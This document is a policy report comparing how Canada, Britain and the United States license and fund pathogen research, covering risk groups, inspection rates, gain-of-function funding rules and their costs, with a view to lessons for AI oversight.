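# National Oversight of Pathogen Research: Which Designs Proved Accountable and Effective, and What They Suggest for AI

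## What is pathogen oversight, and how can it be judged?

Pathogen oversight is the control that governments, funders and research institutions exercise over work with microorganisms and toxins that cause disease. It determines who may hold dangerous organisms, what kind of laboratory the work needs, which experiments may go ahead and what happens after an accident. Canada and Britain license laboratories by law. The United States licenses work with just under seventy listed agents by law and leaves most other work to federal grant terms and university committees. Some laboratories also undergo audits against voluntary standards. People outside biology are now interested in how well these arrangements have worked, because governments are deciding how to oversee the companies that train the most capable AI models.

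Laboratories keep pathogens to learn how they cause disease and to develop tests, vaccines and treatments. Hospitals handle them to diagnose patients, manufacturers need them to make vaccines, and universities use some of them for teaching. Work on the most dangerous pathogens has spread to many countries. In *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 19 countries and Taiwan with laboratories at the highest containment level, and four more countries planning or building one.

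### Three routes to harm

A worker can catch an infection in the laboratory, the organism can get out, or somebody can steal it or misuse it.

Most of the published record concerns infected workers. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found 309 infections, eight of them fatal. It counted any infection that a person caught, or was reasonably assumed to have caught, through laboratory work. Half the cases came from one common bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium. The largest outbreak infected 109 people and was linked to teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 American states. Some of those infected were children who lived with a student or employee. Procedural errors, such as wearing the wrong protective equipment or washing hands poorly after removing gloves, caused 69% of the infections. Only three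 of the 309 involved an organism from the most dangerous class.

*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a newer review that shares several authors with the earlier one, counted 712 infections from 2000 to 2024. That is more than twice the earlier count, and three more years can hardly explain the difference. The newer review draws on 250 reports and the earlier one on 94, so the higher total probably reflects a wider search more than any change in laboratories.

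Escapes are rarer. Blacksell's team found 16 reports of a pathogen leaving its containment after a procedural or engineering failure, including three each for anthrax bacteria, the SARS virus and poliovirus. Infections and escapes overlap, because an infected worker who unknowingly spreads the disease outside also counts as an escape. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped into the British environment. The next year, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the government moved inspection of laboratories that handle animal pathogens to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety regulator.

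Theft and misuse have done most to shape American law. Congress ordered the first controls on transfers of listed agents in 1996, after someone with no right to plague bacteria obtained them by mail order. After the anthrax attacks of October 2001, it extended the controls to also cover possession and use. Britain and Canada wrote their rules in response to accidents, and their regulators concentrate on them and cover a much wider range of organisms.

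Specialists make the same distinction. Biosafety is the set of practices, controls and building features that reduce accidental exposure and release. Biosecurity is the protection of dangerous agents, and of sensitive information about them, against theft, loss, diversion and deliberate release. A single lapse can breach both. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, discovered decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on its campus. Nobody fell ill, but a theft would presumably have gone unnoticed.

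The two aims can also conflict. Publishing what went wrong at a named laboratory helps other laboratories avoid the same accident, but it may also help a thief choose a target. The Health and Safety Executive handles this by publishing licences and enforcement actions while withholding the names of people cleared to work with pathogens.

### Grading the organism and the room

Two scales, both running from 1 to 4, recur throughout the subject. Readers easily confuse them.

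The risk group describes the organism. Risk group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which a treatment may exist, and they pose a high risk to the individual but a low risk to the community. Group 4 agents, such as Ebola virus, usually have no treatment and pose a high risk to both the individual and the community.

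The containment level, or biosafety level (BSL), describes the room and the working practices, and each level adds to the one below. At BSL-1, people work on an open bench in coats and gloves. At BSL-2, the laboratory restricts access, and staff use a ventilated safety cabinet for any procedure that might cause splashes or aerosols. At BSL-3, staff do all the work in these cabinets, in a specially engineered room. A BSL-4 laboratory is airtight and filters its exhaust air, and staff may have to wear full-body protective suits.

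The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, the nearest thing to a global standard, bases precautions on a risk assessment of the planned work, so a group 3 organism does not always need a BSL-3 room. In WHO's COVID-19 example, people run rapid tests outside any laboratory, while growing the live virus calls for heightened precautions. In the United States, the institution chooses the level in consultation with the lead scientist. Because the right level depends on the work, an inspector judging that choice has to understand the experiment as well as the organism.

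### Four designs

The main American biosafety manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, is advisory, but some federal agencies require their grant recipients to follow it, and inspectors who enforce the law on listed agents use it to guide their visits. What a laboratory should do may be the same in each case, but who can require it differs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) divides American oversight into laws with penalties, guidance that binds through grants and contracts, and self-governance. Self-governance covers two different practices, review by an institution's own committee and audit by an outsider against a published standard.

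| Design | Whom it binds | Authority behind it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licensing | Anyone who works with the specified pathogens, whoever pays | An act of the legislature, with legal penalties | Government inspectors |
| Funder condition | Institutions and researchers who take the money | The terms of a grant or contract | The funding agency, relying heavily on what the institution tells it |
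| Institutional self-review | Researchers at that institution | The institution's own rules, often because a funder demands a committee | A committee or officer of the same institution |
| Certification | Organisations that choose to apply | A published standard, such as ISO 35001 | An outside auditor |

The American example of statutory licensing is the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which the health and agriculture departments run jointly. Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without registering. Companies and private laboratories must register on the same terms as universities.

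The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) is the current American example of oversight through funding conditions. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful and could have serious consequences for society. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls into that class. A review body at their institution then weighs doubtful cases, and a single government-wide panel makes a recommendation before any money is paid out. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The design is limited because, as a footnote in the policy acknowledges, stopping all such research in the country, whoever funds it, would take further legislation.

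Institutional self-review usually means an institutional biosafety committee, which NIH requires of institutions that receive its funding for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Many institutions also choose to have the committee review other hazardous work. Certification has the most limited reach of the four. ISO 35001, from the International Organization for Standardization, specifies how an organisation should manage biological risk, but laboratories only have to adopt it if a government or customer requires it.

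Laboratories are often subject to several oversight designs at once. An American university that engineers a listed agent with NIH money must register with FSAP, follow NIH's guidelines and submit the experiment to its own committee. A private company that funds its own work on an unlisted organism may be subject to none of these requirements.

### Accountable and effective

An oversight regime is accountable if someone outside the laboratory can find out what happened there and impose a consequence. It is effective if it makes accidents fewer or smaller at an acceptable cost. A regime can meet either standard without meeting the other.

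That private company may employ excellent staff and go twenty years without an infection, and its methods would then be effective. But if something did go wrong, federal biosafety policy would give no outsider a right to hear of it, and the company would have no grant for a funder to withdraw. The opposite is just as possible. A government could publish every accident and prosecute the worst offenders without changing the number of accidents much, because most recorded infections come from unintended slips in technique, which prosecution is unlikely to prevent.

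In the United States, FSAP inspectors visit a laboratory before granting or renewing its registration, which lasts at most three years, and generally return at least once in between. The health department's inspector general can impose fines. Even so, in 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. No one fell ill. The episode shows that powers to inspect and punish do not guarantee that mistakes will be found, though laboratories might well do worse without inspections.

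It also matters to whom a regime is accountable. Swiss laboratories are accountable to the state, which can prosecute serious violations and shut a laboratory down. But Swiss authorities do not tell the public about exposures because, an official told GAO, exposures generally do not affect the public. Residents near a Swiss laboratory therefore have to trust that the regulator is diligent. Britain publishes more, so outsiders can criticise its regulators more easily.

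Effectiveness is harder to establish than accountability, partly because countries that are more open about infections can appear to have more of them. In the Blacksell review, 238 of the 309 infections occurred in the United States, but Blacksell and colleagues warn that relying on public information biases their results. According to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, few countries require laboratories to report accidents. A country may therefore have no recorded infections only because none were reported.

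The other is cost. FSAP's two halves had a combined budget of about $26.5 million in fiscal year 2016 for 276 registered laboratories, or about $96,000 each. That excludes what the laboratories spend on compliance and the value of research they delay or abandon, which are probably the larger cost.

### GAO's five elements

Results are hard to count, so auditors tend to judge the regulator instead. In its 2017 review of FSAP, GAO used five elements of effective oversight, which are also convenient for judging other regimes.

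Independence requires the overseer to be structurally separate from those it oversees. The ability to perform reviews means having both the access and the working knowledge to tell whether a laboratory complies. An FSAP inspection can take two inspectors two days at a small laboratory, or up to ten inspectors two weeks at a large complex. Technical expertise means having enough skilled staff to make sound safety and security assessments. Transparency, in GAO's definition, means giving key information, as applicable, to those most affected by the operations. This is a weaker requirement than publication, and what it demands depends heavily on whether "those most affected" means the regulated laboratories or people living nearby. Enforcement authority means clear and sufficient power to make laboratories comply.

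Independence, transparency and enforcement mostly affect accountability. Expertise and good reviews are the elements most likely to prevent an accident, because expert reviewers can recognise bad practice. A regulator could therefore do well on the first three elements and still miss the errors that cause most infections.

GAO had already used the five elements in a 2008 review of how the Department of Energy oversees its nuclear facilities and in 2010 testimony on oil and gas management. It applied them to pathogen research because that work, like those industries, can produce accidents that are unlikely but far-reaching. GAO then discussed the elements with FSAP's senior officials, two professional societies and 18 experts whom the National Academy of Sciences helped to convene, who generally agreed that they were appropriate. This was a reasonable check, but it gathered only opinions,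 some of them from the people under review, and could not show that laboratories have fewer accidents when their regulators satisfy the list.

GAO's assessment was also qualitative. It produced no scores, so it cannot be used to rank countries' regulators. In 2017 GAO found that FSAP fell short on every element, including independence, because some registered laboratories belonged to the agencies that run the programme. GAO has since closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. Its grounds include written procedures for deciding which agency inspects whose laboratories, an outside review of the programme's structure, a scoring system for scheduling inspections and a 12-course training programme for new inspectors. These are sensible changes to the regulator, but GAO did not have to establish that exposures or releases had fallen before closing the recommendations.

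## How does a legal licence to work with pathogens operate?

Canada is the easiest place to follow a licence from application to renewal because its law starts from a general prohibition. Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), nobody may knowingly possess, use, produce, store, transfer, import or dispose of a human pathogen or toxin without a licence from the health minister. According to the Canada Gazette's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2014), earlier federal rules covered only imported pathogens, so they did not apply to a laboratory that isolated a dangerous organism from a Canadian patient. The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the licensing system, which began on 1 December 2015.

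### From application to licence

Suppose private investors set up a vaccine company in Calgary that wants to work with *Salmonella* now and anthrax bacteria later. *Salmonella* belongs to risk group 2, and the Act covers groups 2 to 4, so the company needs a licence before its first culture arrives, regardless of who funds it. Businesses hold the most licences. The agency's *Biosecurity Program Annual Report* (2020) counted 979 licences at the end of March 2018, of which industry held 448, more than hospitals and universities combined. Amateur biologists held none, because they work with risk group 1 organisms such as brewer's yeast, which need no licence.

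Applying for a licence is free, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Licensing program* page. The company must name a representative, who deals with the agency, and a biological safety officer, who oversees safety and security in the laboratory. Since March 2026 the company must also be incorporated or otherwise organised in Canada, and both people must ordinarily live there. A foreign firm would therefore have to set up a Canadian company.

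The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015) set out the safety officer's job. The officer checks the licence application, arranges training, periodically inspects and audits the laboratories, and tells the licence holder in writing when somebody persists in breaking the rules. Some matters go straight to the minister, such as a shipment of a high-risk pathogen that fails to arrive within a day of its expected time. Anyone who obstructs the officer breaches the licence. But the officer usually works for the licence holder, and the listed functions do not include stopping an experiment. An individual who holds a licence may also be its safety officer.

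Because the company intends to do research, it must also submit a Plan for Administrative Oversight. The regulations count product development as research, so the requirement covers businesses as well as universities. The agency's *Plan for Administrative Oversight for Pathogens and Toxins in a Research Setting* explains that the requirement exists because researchers work autonomously and lines of responsibility in research institutions are often unclear. Some institutions had also been using federal import permits as an internal control and needed a substitute when those permits ended. The Plan has ten elements, including a commitment from senior management, a description of who does what, and an account of how the institution identifies, assesses and controls risks, including the risk that somebody could misuse its research.

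The Plan requirement makes institutional self-review a condition of a statutory licence, and it is the least strict part of the process. The agency will not license research without a Plan, but according to its guidance, the "quality and completeness" of a Plan will not delay the licence, because officials will help applicants finish it. The regulations require the minister to determine only that the applicant has developed a plan. A poor plan may therefore lead to more correspondence between the company and officials, but not to refusal of a licence.

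The company files everything through an online portal. Officials check the details and any past record of compliance, then set the licence conditions. The legal test is whether, in the minister's opinion, the work "poses no undue risk" to the health, safety or security of the public. In 2017–18 the agency took an average of 17 business days to issue a risk group 2 licence, and at most 71. Most of that year's applications were amendments to existing licences, so a new applicant might wait longer than the average.

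### Terms, clearances and exemptions

A licence names the holder, the safety officer, the facility, the period and the permitted organisms. For risk group 2, it normally covers every organism in the group across a broad area of the organisation. For groups 3 and 4, it covers a specific list of pathogens in a defined laboratory.

Licence conditions can be brief. One condition in Thunder Bay Regional Health Sciences Centre's *Pathogens and Toxins License 2025 2030* (2025), which covers risk group 2 work at an Ontario hospital, requires the facility to meet the containment level 2 requirements of whichever version of the Canadian Biosafety Standard is in effect. Because the detailed rules are in the standard, the government can change what about a thousand licence holders must do by revising it, without reissuing licences or returning to Parliament. This makes the system quick to update, but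 legislators never vote on most of the rules that matter in a laboratory.

To work with anthrax bacteria, which are in risk group 3, the Calgary company needs a new licence, which lasts at most three years instead of five. According to an official cited in a 2023 case study for Arb Research, a research consultancy, applicants for groups 3 and 4 must submit a biosecurity plan and have a site inspection before they receive a licence. Once licensed, the company must notify the minister before making any change to its building, equipment or procedures that could affect containment.

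Working with anthrax in Canada also requires a personal security clearance. The requirement covers some of the group 3 and 4 pathogens on an export-control list kept by the Australia Group, an informal association of governments that tries to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. It also covers certain toxins above a set quantity. Each applicant supplies fingerprints, five years of addresses and employers, and details of a spouse or partner. The minister then obtains a criminal record check, police files, an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and a credit check, presumably because people in debt are easier to bribe. A clearance lasts up to five years.

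Someone without clearance may enter only with a cleared colleague, who must stay in the same room and can escort only one person at a time. Anyone the minister has refused clearance may not enter even with an escort and must wait five years before reapplying. For a small company, the delay in getting clearance may matter more than the intrusion. In 2017–18 the agency issued 45% of straightforward clearances within its standard of 80 business days, against a target of 80%.

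Several activities need no licence. Diagnostic laboratories are exempt if they do not cultivate the organism, or if they grow it only in a sealed container that they decontaminate afterwards, provided it is neither a prion nor one of the pathogens that require clearance. Veterinary clinics may test for risk group 2 organisms while treating animals. The Act does not cover pathogens in their natural setting, including those inside a sick person, or approved medicines that contain them. These exemptions help keep ordinary medicine out of the system, but according to Arb, most diagnostic facilities still need a licence because they keep control samples.

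Federal and provincial bodies also need licences, because the Act binds them. But the defence minister may withhold information from the regulator on national-security grounds.

### Inspection and renewal

An inspector may enter at any reasonable time, take samples, seize materials, copy records and order the company to correct a fault at its own expense. Since the 2026 amendments, an inspector may also enter a computer system remotely, as long as the person in charge knows.

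How often the agency inspects a laboratory depends on the risk group. In 2017–18 it inspected both risk group 4 licences, 28 of the 61 at group 3, and 45 of the 885 at group 2. At that rate, a group 2 laboratory, such as one working with *Salmonella*, would be inspected about once in twenty years. The official target of 2% a year implied once in fifty. By 2023, according to the official Arb interviewed, the interval had fallen to roughly eight years, and the agency hoped to reach five.

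Eight years is still longer than the maximum licence term. At renewal the agency reviews the application and the holder's record, so the Calgary company could renew its *Salmonella* licence without ever having been inspected. This is a defensible use of a small inspectorate's time if group 2 accidents stay minor, but it leaves the regulator relying on the safety officer and the company's own reports in the part of the system that contains 93% of the licences.

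In 2017–18 inspectors recorded 481 departures from the biosafety standard and 14 breaches of the Act or regulations. At risk group 2 the most common problem was programme management, typically a failure to reassess training needs regularly. At risk group 3 it was record-keeping, and more than half of those deficiencies concerned the inventory, such as a failure to record a pathogen's location. Such gaps matter more for biosecurity than for biosafety.

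### Britain's three permissions and the American register

Britain has no single equivalent of the Canadian licence. The review that led the government to move inspection to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also recommended a single legal framework. According to HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens*, the government could not deliver one because the rules rest on two Acts of Parliament and some of the powers belong to Scotland and Wales. The rules a laboratory must follow therefore depend on what it works with.

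Under the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002, an employer must notify the Health and Safety Executive at least 20 working days before first using human pathogens from groups 2, 3 or 4 at particular premises. The notice period gives the regulator time to ask questions, but the employer does not have to wait for approval.

Genetic modification falls under a stricter set of rules, the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014. The laboratory assesses the risk with advice from a safety committee and places the work in one of four classes. It must notify the regulator of class 2 work and get the regulator's written consent for classes 3 and 4. Possessing an animal pathogen named in the Specified Animal Pathogens Orders, such as foot-and-mouth virus, is unlawful without a full licence.

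The American Federal Select Agent Program resembles the upper end of the Canadian system. A laboratory that wants to hold anthrax bacteria must register, name a responsible official and submit its staff to FBI checks. Certain experiments need separate federal approval, including those that would give a listed agent resistance to an important drug. Canada has about a ninth of the US population, but it had more than three times as many licences in 2018 as the American program had registered laboratories in 2016, mainly because Canadian law covers organisms as common as *Salmonella*.

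### One unlisted pathogen in three countries

The three laws differ most over organisms that are not yet on any list. Suppose the company isolates a new bacterium from a patient's wound. The bacterium can cause serious disease but rarely does. The company's scientists plan to insert a gene that they expect will make it spread more easily between people. The company takes no public money.

In Canada the Act applies as soon as the company cultivates the bacterium. It defines a human pathogen as one that is listed in the official registry, or is unlisted but falls into risk group 2, 3 or 4. Synthetic forms count too, so the Act would still apply if the company built the organism from ordered DNA. To find the risk group, the company follows the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Pathogen Risk Assessment Guideline*, which covers both unlisted and modified organisms. It fills in a template using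 the scientific literature and sends it to the agency, which validates the result and adds the organism to its database. This bacterium would probably fall into group 2, so the company needs a licence before it modifies anything.

The regulations require anyone who intends to make a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment to notify the licence holder and the safety officer in writing, but not the minister. Yet if a change makes a pathogen less dangerous, the licence holder must tell the minister without delay. The main safeguard against enhancement is the limit on what a licence covers. A group 2 licence does not cover a modified bacterium that belongs in group 3, so the company must obtain another licence before producing it.

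If an unlicensed laboratory accidentally turns a harmless organism into a group 2 pathogen, it must inform the minister without delay and then destroy the organism or transfer it to a licensed facility. If it does so, it has not broken the law by possessing the organism.

In Britain the company must classify the unlisted bacterium itself, choosing the higher group if in doubt, and notify the Health and Safety Executive before first using it. The planned insertion also falls under the genetic modification rules, whatever the organism is called and whoever funds it. If the risk assessment puts the work in class 3, the company must wait for consent. British law is therefore more likely than Canadian law to bring this experiment to a regulator before it starts. But if scientists made the bacterium more transmissible by passing it repeatedly through animals, without genetic engineering, only the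 weaker notification duty would apply.

In the United States, the company does not have to register anything. The select agent rules cover modified forms of listed agents, and they would apply if the inserted gene produced a listed toxin, but they don't cover an unlisted bacterium with an unlisted gene. The company would need a federal import permit if it brought the organism from abroad, and it must follow ordinary workplace-safety law, but neither requirement involves a government biologist examining the experiment.

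| | Canada | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the law in | The organism's danger | Its danger, and separately the use of genetic modification | The organism's presence on a list |
| Before holding the bacterium | Risk assessment and a licence | Self-classification and notification | No registration |
| Before modifying it | Written notice to the licence holder and safety officer; a new licence if the risk group rises | Risk assessment, then notification or consent according to class | No federal approval |
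| Who judges the danger | The company proposes, the agency validates | The company, with the regulator able to challenge it | Officials, when they revise the list |

### Lists against risk assessment

The American approach has advantages. A scientist can quickly find out whether the law applies, and an inspector can check a freezer's contents against a list. Punishment is also fairer when the rule is plain, a principle reflected in Canada's Act. For a pathogen in the public registry, a court may convict only if the registry was reasonably accessible at the time and showed the organism's risk group. For an unlisted organism, the prosecution would have to argue about how likely it was to cause serious disease, which is what separates group 2 from group 3. The offence also requires that the person acted knowingly, so a company that honestly misjudged a new organism might well escape conviction.

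A list covers only the dangers that somebody has foreseen. In November 2021 the US government added to its list any virus made by inserting virulence genes from the 2003 SARS virus into the virus that causes COVID-19. Officials deserve credit for acting before any disaster, but they could do so only because they had thought of that combination, and biologists can make far more combinations than a committee can name.

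Risk assessment covers unnamed pathogens, but the result depends on the assessor. The Canadian agency once classed *Candida auris*, a fungus that causes serious hospital infections, in risk group 1 for humans. It later reassessed the fungus and moved it to group 2, according to *Certain Biological Agents now Regulated and Pathogens Requiring a Licence to Import*, a notice from the customs broker Livingston International. Laboratories that could previously keep the fungus without a licence then needed one, although it had presumably not become more dangerous.

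The agency can also classify strains of the same species differently. It puts *E. coli* as a species in group 2, but the laboratory strain K12, which students use in practical classes, is in group 1 and needs no licence.

Engineered organisms are the hardest to assess, because applicants rely on published literature and a new organism has none. The agency's *Canadian Biosafety Guideline Pathogen Risk Assessment* does not require a particular method. The official interviewed by Arb thought the system could cope even with organisms designed using AI, since each needs an assessment before work starts. But the official conceded that a wholly unknown pathogen would be hard to classify, and that the agency would struggle to justify group 4 without evidence. The number of assessments could also be a problem. A 2019 internal audit found delays in reviewing them, though the auditors thought it very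 unlikely that laboratories had used the wrong containment in the meantime.

Canada uses risk assessment, but its strictest controls still work from lists. It bans outright everything on one schedule, which contained only smallpox when Arb's author checked. Security clearance depends on the export-control list, so staff working on an engineered group 3 pathogen unrelated to anything on that list would need a licensed laboratory but no personal clearance. The minister can close such a gap by emergency order, but only if there is serious or imminent danger.

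This combination still seems better than a list alone. The general duty covers unlisted organisms, and the registry makes the rules clear for everyone else. But it works only if companies recognise that a new organism might be dangerous and the agency has enough competent assessors to check their answers, because spending on inspectors will not make up for a shortage of assessors.

### What licensing costs

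Arb's case study summarises the cost-benefit analysis that the Public Health Agency prepared for the 2015 regulations. The agency expected the regulations to cost regulated organisations C$2.4 million and government C$6.8 million in the first year, and C$19.4 million and C$77.3 million respectively over twenty years. The organisations' share averages about C$1,000 a year for each of roughly a thousand licences, but a company with an anthrax laboratory will spend far more staff time and face far longer delays than a food manufacturer that tests for *Salmonella*.

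The agency's own spending was also modest in the early years. In 2017–18 the programme had 71 full-time staff and a budget of C$9.2 million, or about C$9,400 per licence. The American scheme spent about ten times as much per registered laboratory, mostly because every American registrant holds a listed agent, while not all Canadian licensees do. Canadian costs rose to C$41.8 million in 2020–21, after the pandemic began, and Arb expected government spending to substantially exceed the twenty-year estimate.

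The agency estimated that one SARS-type outbreak would cause damage worth more than 200 times the regulations' annual cost, so a 0.5% reduction in the yearly risk of an outbreak would be enough to break even. This is a reasonable way to show that a small reduction would justify the regulations, but nobody measured how much licensing reduces the risk.

### A favourable verdict and a warning

Arb's case study is the most favourable independent assessment of the Canadian regime. Its author judged the system "quite effective relative to other systems" with 75% confidence, meaning a 75% chance of still holding this view after 40 more hours of work. The strongest reasons concern the system's design: the law covers both public and private laboratories and extends to engineered organisms, and the agency follows up incident reports. The author also cited very high compliance, because laboratories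 had resolved at least 98% of compliance problems within the deadline for three years running.

That figure deserves less weight than the design does, because it measures how promptly laboratories fix faults after someone finds them. A laboratory that goes eight years without an inspection contributes few faults. The author similarly objected that the agency's headline indicator rewards correction over prevention. Nobody collected accident figures before the Act, so there is no baseline to show whether accidents have fallen. The author also acknowledged that the study took about 16 hours and relied heavily on government documents and a conversation with one official. The study is good evidence of how the rules work but weak evidence of their effect.

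The author found little criticism of the regime, and most of it was procedural. Federal officials had been harsher in private. *Major gaps in Canada's rules for high-security labs, federal experts warned* (Reevely, 2023), published by the Canadian business news site The Logic on 1 February 2023, described a presentation that two senior Public Health Agency officials gave to top civil servants in June 2022. The officials knew of 34 high-containment laboratories being built, renovated or proposed, 31 of them outside direct federal control. If all 34 went ahead, the agency would need to carry out about 50% more inspections of such laboratories each year.

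Two of the proposed laboratories would operate at Level 4, including one at the University of Saskatchewan. Until then, only the federal government had run Level 4 laboratories in Canada, and some security requirements came from policies that bind only government operations. A university laboratory holding Ebola virus would therefore have had to meet the biosafety rules but not all of the security requirements. The officials also warned that the regulators lacked the expertise to monitor physical security and cybersecurity.

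Volker Gerdts, the Saskatchewan laboratory's director, told The Logic that reviewers examine every experiment there before it starts. This goes beyond the written notice that the regulations require, and suggests that officials can make up for thin rules through licence conditions and close contact with a handful of high-risk laboratories. This would be harder to sustain across 34 new projects.

The government has since closed part of the gap. On 5 January 2026, compliance with the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosecurity Addendum to the Canadian Biosafety Standard, Third Edition* became a condition of every risk group 4 licence, so the new security requirements apply to universities as well as federal laboratories. The Act's first major update since 2015 followed on 26 March. The agency's summary, *Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026), lists the residency rule, a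 duty to record everyone with remote access to a laboratory, a lower threshold for reporting incidents, higher penalties for certain offences, and the online registry that replaced the old schedules.

It is less clear whether inspectors will have the expertise they need. The amended Act lets them bring anyone whose help they believe necessary, so the Public Health Agency of Canada could borrow a cybersecurity specialist from another department, though the Act cannot ensure that enough specialists are available. The detailed rules were also unfinished. The agency first put amendments to the regulations on its forward plan in autumn 2019 and was aiming to publish a draft in spring 2026. In *New Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026), a notice of 20 May, it told laboratories to keep following the existing regulations while the new ones went through the usual process.

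## What can a funder enforce through its grant conditions?

An American company can engineer an unlisted bacterium without consulting a federal biologist, but a university that does the same work on a federal grant must follow the funder's rules. The funding agency can refuse, attach conditions to, suspend or end an award, and it can bar an institution from future awards. It cannot close a laboratory, and it has no power over anyone who can do without its money.

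Successive administrations have used funding terms to control experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, and they have rewritten those terms often.

### Five policies in fourteen years

The first policy, in 2012, required federal agencies to search their portfolios for dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse. It covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment. A companion policy in 2014 required universities and other institutions to look for such work themselves.

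In October 2014 the government also stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was still in force in May 2016. According to a meeting summary from the federal biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2016), officials expected the White House to lead work on a replacement once the board had made its recommendations. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens that have been made more transmissible or virulent and that could spread widely among people and cause serious disease.

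Under the framework, a group of department officials reviewed proposals before NIH could fund them, but only those NIH referred. By early 2023 the group had reviewed three projects. Such experiments may be rare, but the low number may also reflect how narrowly NIH read the definition.

The framework's coverage was also open to dispute. In 2022 NIH rebuked Boston University for not seeking permission to test a modified COVID-19 virus on mice. The modified strain was less lethal than the original, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to tell the agency. Most large universities mix federal money with their own, so such disputes are hard to avoid when a safety rule depends on who funded the work.

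In May 2024 the White House science office merged the earlier policies into one. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that the new policy replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and added threats to crops and livestock. More studies would need special review, but the rules were narrower than those proposed the previous year, according to a report from the journal Science carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Institutions had a year to prepare. NIH published its own instructions in January 2025, and *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) lists seven countries where NIH would not fund the covered research, including China, Russia and Iran.

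On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Two days later NIH withdrew its instructions. By then, universities had spent a year preparing for rules that NIH no longer applied.

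The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025. Later that month Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the order's deadlines had passed with no new policy. It quoted Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, who called the delay "very disappointing". Nickels had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go in August. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

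In the meantime NIH enforced the order directly. From 7 May 2025 it refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. Its notice of 18 June, *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), went further. According to the University of Maine's guidance to its researchers, NIH would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. The notice also required every award holder to review its own projects. NIH acted quickly, but it depended on grant holders to identify the research it wanted to stop, and Reason reported signs that the agency was still funding risky virology.

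### One proposal under the July 2026 policy

Suppose a university virologist wants an NIH grant to test a new antiviral drug against a strain of bird flu. She plans to grow the virus with the drug to see whether resistant mutants emerge. Drug developers do this routinely, because doctors need to know how quickly a medicine might stop working.

Under the U.S. Government's policy, the work must first be classified. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, and falls under the funding ban, if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include greater transmissibility, a change in the species or tissues that the agent can infect, the ability to defeat a vaccine, and resistance to a useful treatment. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions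 that impairs the health system.

A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to the same outcomes. An agency may fund this research only after a federal review confirms that it is not in the prohibited category.

The virologist attests to her classification in writing before she applies. If she thinks either category might fit, she must also analyse the risks and benefits with her university's institutional review entity. This committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. The policy encourages universities to include local residents but does not require it, so every member may be a colleague of the applicant. The quality of the analysis therefore depends on how candidly institutions review their own research. A designated official, the institutional contact, then certifies that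 the application is accurate and truthful.

NIH reviews the attestation and can reclassify the project. If NIH is considering funding work that may be dangerous gain-of-function research, the virologist and the review entity must write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must describe how she will change the experiment to avoid dangerous gain-of-function research, for example by substituting a weakened strain. The policy does not accept a plan for doing the prohibited experiment safely, however good the laboratory.

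The assessment and the plan go to the government-wide panel, which the policy calls the independent third-party review body. The panel should respond within 90 days where practicable. Agency heads can request a 30-day review if the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The panel recommends what to do, and the agency decides.

If she receives the grant, the university's review entity checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. She must stop if the risk increases. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, she has 24 hours to tell the review entity, the institutional contact and NIH.

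Most applicants will presumably attest that neither category applies to them. Each year, the panel may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations. This improves on the 2017 framework because the panel can examine proposals that nobody referred. But the policy sets no minimum, so the panel could audit none. The policy also does not provide for laboratory inspections. An auditor who reads proposals can find a scientist who described her plans truthfully and misclassified them, but would probably miss one whose experiments differed from her proposal.

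The panel must publicly name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out personal details, business secrets and anything that might compromise security. The funding agencies send separate annual reports to the White House.

### The cost of a false answer

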